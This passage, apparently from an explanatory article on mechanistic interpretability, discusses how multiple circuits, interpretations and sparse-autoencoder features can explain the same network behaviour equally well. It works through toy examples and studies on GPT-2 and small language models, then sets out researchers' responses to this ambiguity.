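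The non-profit Alignment Research Center sets a similarly strict standard in AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. A good explanation should make it possible to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. The networks' tasks include finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network the researchers considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. They had also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network without fully understanding it.

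Given these difficulties, many researchers accept incomplete explanations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without a designer, and argue that studying the models is more like biology than engineering. Biologists can establish what an organ does without accounting for every molecule in it. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes.

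The GPT-2 circuit is an incomplete explanation that proved useful. It finds the right name partly by detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name as well. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the new errors, because some of its heads attend to the second mention of the right name, and the sentences they originally studied never mentioned that name twice.

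## When several explanations pass the same tests

Two different explanations of the same behaviour can both pass a test. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, p and q, is 1 and the other is 0. It has four neurons:

a = ReLU(p − q), b = ReLU(q − p), c = ReLU(p + q), d = ReLU(p + q − 1)

Its output is y = a + b + c − 2d, and it answers "yes" if y is above ½.

| p, q | a + b | c − 2d | y | Answer |
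|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Keeping only neurons a and b gives the right answer on all four inputs, and so does keeping only neurons c and d. Two researchers might therefore find circuits that share no neurons. One might report that the network computes "p without q, or q without p", and the other that it adds the inputs and cancels the sum when both are present.

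Researchers who agree on the circuit's neurons, weights and activations can still interpret them differently. If an active neuron stands for "true", a means "p and not q", and the output is true when a or b is true. If an inactive neuron stands for "true", a means "if p, then q", and the output is true unless a and b are both true.

### Small networks where every explanation can be listed

To find out how common this is, Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The researchers tested the two main ways of looking for a mechanistic explanation:

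- "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then works out what the circuit computes.
- "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the activations for a place where the network could be carrying it out, using interventions to check the match.

Neither strategy led to a single answer. With the first, the researchers found 85 circuits in one network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. With the second, they found 159 valid mappings between algorithms and activations. The numbers grew with the size of the network. The researchers also found the same ambiguity in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

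The explanations differ less than these totals suggest. Some interpretations may differ only in what counts as "true", and with nine neurons that choice alone would allow 2⁹, or 512, readings. A function of two Boolean inputs also has only four possible input combinations, so reproducing its behaviour is an easy test. But these networks were small enough for the researchers to examine every candidate. Researchers studying a language model usually stop at the first good explanation, so they don't learn how many others would have passed.

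### Which neurons turn "Scar" into "Simba"

In a second study, Yavuz looked for alternatives in ordinary language models. The study followed a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. It is unclear from the public account whether all 18 were necessary, or whether removing others would have worked as well.

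Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Three small models could each answer about half of these questions. For each question that a model answered correctly with a sufficient margin, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they have on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every subset.

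| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model came to prefer the first-step answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer began with the first-step answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers changed by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed, depending on the question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed | 3 | 7 | 7 |

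On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. A report that 12 neurons change the answer would be true, but the change does not require all 12.

Non-overlapping alternatives were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead of less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a lead of 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen and calls the analysis exploratory. It covers at most 11 questions per model, so the link needs a new test with a cut-off fixed in advance.

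Part of the link is arithmetic. If the neurons' effects added up exactly, two separate subsets could each overturn a lead of 4 only if the whole group could shift it by more than 8. The same group could contain several separate subsets that each overturn a lead of 2. In practice the effects added up only roughly, but the median group shifted the lead by 1.5 times the lead's size in Qwen, compared with 1.9 times in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma, and Qwen had the fewest separate alternatives. Finding two such subsets therefore shows that either is enough to change the answer, but not that either is enough to produce it or that the model stores the answer twice.

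Part of the patch's effect is disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba". Giving the neurons their values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed about 85 to 92 per cent of the right answer's lead. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and the study does not refute Goodfire's demonstration.

### Circuits in GPT-2 with little in common

Whole circuits can differ too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the Mary and John sentences, where GPT-2 has to pick the right name. After finding one circuit by pruning, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and each always ranked the right name above the other when run alone. They shared 96 connections. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of those sizes would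 share only about 46.

Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged more than 99 per cent accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique mechanism, or even a set of essential components, but for the task as a whole there seems to be a small common core with many interchangeable connections around it. The 11 shared connections alone got over 90 per cent of the sentences right, and 3 of them got 86.7 per cent. The model still did well after losing any one of those three, but its accuracy fell to about 31 per cent after losing any two. With all three excluded, the search found good circuits for each of the two possible name orders, but none that worked for both.

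### Features that change with the seed and the size of the dictionary

With learned features, the choice of explanation begins before anyone describes a unit, because SAEs that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights, can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30 per cent of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, recurred with another seed.

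In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About half of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

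Unstable features may still reflect something real. Suppose the network uses 20 directions that all lie in one plane. Many different sets of directions can describe that plane, so two SAEs may both find it but learn completely different features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

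In GPT-2, the space occupied by one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well. But that space has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. Agreement on such a large space is much weaker than agreement on a plane, and it does not show what any particular feature stands for.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed the information they carried. Others mostly repeated information the smaller SAE already contained, in a more specific form or in combination.

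For example, images might show one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each shape and colour, while a larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, using them separately adds an activity penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature needs a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein in GPT-2 could be split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

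### Demanding stricter tests

One response is to use harder tests, since fewer explanations may pass them. In the opening example, the four ordinary inputs cannot distinguish the two circuits, but other inputs can.

| p, q | Whole network | Only a and b | Only c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½ | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 10 | yes | yes | no |

Each circuit fails once, so the stricter test rejects both. Intervening on such inputs adds evidence. For example, setting d to 0 at (0, 10) raises y from 2 to 20, which an account based only on a and b cannot predict.

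Testing on unusual inputs does not always show which explanation is better. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons, trained on the same task as the opening example. Neither noisy inputs nor inputs outside the training range, such as (0, 10), clearly separated the two best sets of neurons. In a version of the network trained without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on inputs outside the training range. Training had done little to determine how the full network behaves on such inputs, so a circuit that matches it there may do so partly by accident.

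A later post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, got further by exchanging activations between inputs, both inside and outside each circuit. Several circuits scored perfectly when the tests covered only whether the circuit could produce the right answer and whether the answer depended on it. When the tests also covered what the rest of the network could do without the circuit, one set of neurons did best, but several ways of connecting those neurons still tied.

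*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, a proof that a circuit agrees with the network over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. Such a proof rules out failures between the tested points, but a second circuit could have an equally good proof.

Researchers can check whether stricter tests help by counting how many candidate explanations survive each one. In a large network they can't list every candidate, but they can search for a rival, as Chen and colleagues did, and run the same tests on it. They should fix the range of inputs beforehand, because otherwise they could keep extending it until the tests favor their preferred circuit.

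### Claiming only what the surviving explanations share

Another response is to assert only what the passing explanations have in common. Some differences between them do not matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail, so a network will have more than one. For example, "adds two numbers" and a description of how the network carries digits can both be correct.

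Some evidence suggests that different explanations can have a substantial part in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes work that tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and tended to recur in models of other sizes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which changing the input statistics led to structurally different circuits that carried out the same computation.

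This response is the easiest to put into practice. For features, researchers can train several SAEs and report how often each feature recurs. This check distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable features largely disappeared, although descriptions of the features could still score well. For circuits, researchers can repeat the search with different seeds, prompts and replacement values and keep the parts that recur. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise describes checking whether different methods reach equivalent features as easier than checking whether any of them has found the true ones.

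The matching rule has to be strict, though. When Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature of one SAE with its closest counterpart in another, one moderately similar pair had the descriptions "medical topics" and "mathematical expressions, code snippets". Runs can also agree and still be wrong, because they may all share a bias, such as the one towards "blue square".

Sometimes the explanations share too little for the overlap to be useful. In GPT-2, it would be reasonable to report the 11 common connections. But the two circuits in the opening example share no neurons. All they have in common is their behaviour, answering "yes" when exactly one input is 1, which was known before anyone looked inside the network.

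### Choosing by simplicity or by use

If several explanations fit equally well, it seems natural to prefer the simplest. A short explanation is easier to understand and test, and leaves less room for unnecessary parts. But the smallest circuit can be hard to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example of a circuit with three components that breaks if any one is removed, but still works if a certain two are removed together. This can happen when those two cancel each other out. A search that removes one component at a time would keep all three.

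Explanations may also tie. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* found circuits with the same accuracy and number of connections but different arrangements. Simplicity can also mislead, since a dictionary with a feature for "blue square" needs fewer active features per image but more features overall. Counting the parts of an explanation does not show which parts the network uses. In the opening example, the network uses all four neurons, so every two-neuron circuit is simpler than the correct explanation.

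The case for choosing the most useful explanation is stronger, at least for people with a definite purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict and control the network. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

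It is easy to check whether an explanation is useful for a particular task. Someone who wants to stop the example network from answering "yes" might set a and b to 0, but the network would still answer "yes" whenever exactly one input is 1, because c and d are enough. The explanation would fail for this purpose, even though it predicts every ordinary answer. An explanation chosen for one use needs a new test before anyone relies on it for a different use.

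### Several accounts that are true together

The last response is that the explanations may be compatible. If a network does the same job in two ways at once, an account of either one is true but incomplete. On the input (1, 0), both a and c are active and push y up, so a full explanation has to mention both routes. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of GPT-2, arguing that their alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are already at work in normal use.

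We can test this claim in the full network. Both routes should be active before any intervention. Removing either one should not change the answer, and removing both should destroy it. The example passes because y still exceeds ½ when it should if we remove either pair of neurons, and is always 0 if we remove all four.

Chen and colleagues' two circuits do not pass so easily. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two names. This is probably because the removed connections include the small core that both circuits depend on. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal ruins the model's performance, so it was unlikely to return a circuit if another could do the same job independently.

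Their theoretical argument also allows a less interesting explanation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large network must contain different sets of connections whose contributions add up to nearly the same result, because there are so many sets to choose from. Such a set gives the right answer when run alone, but it need not correspond to a separate process in the network. The removal test can distinguish these cases, because an independent process should still produce the answer when the other circuit is removed.
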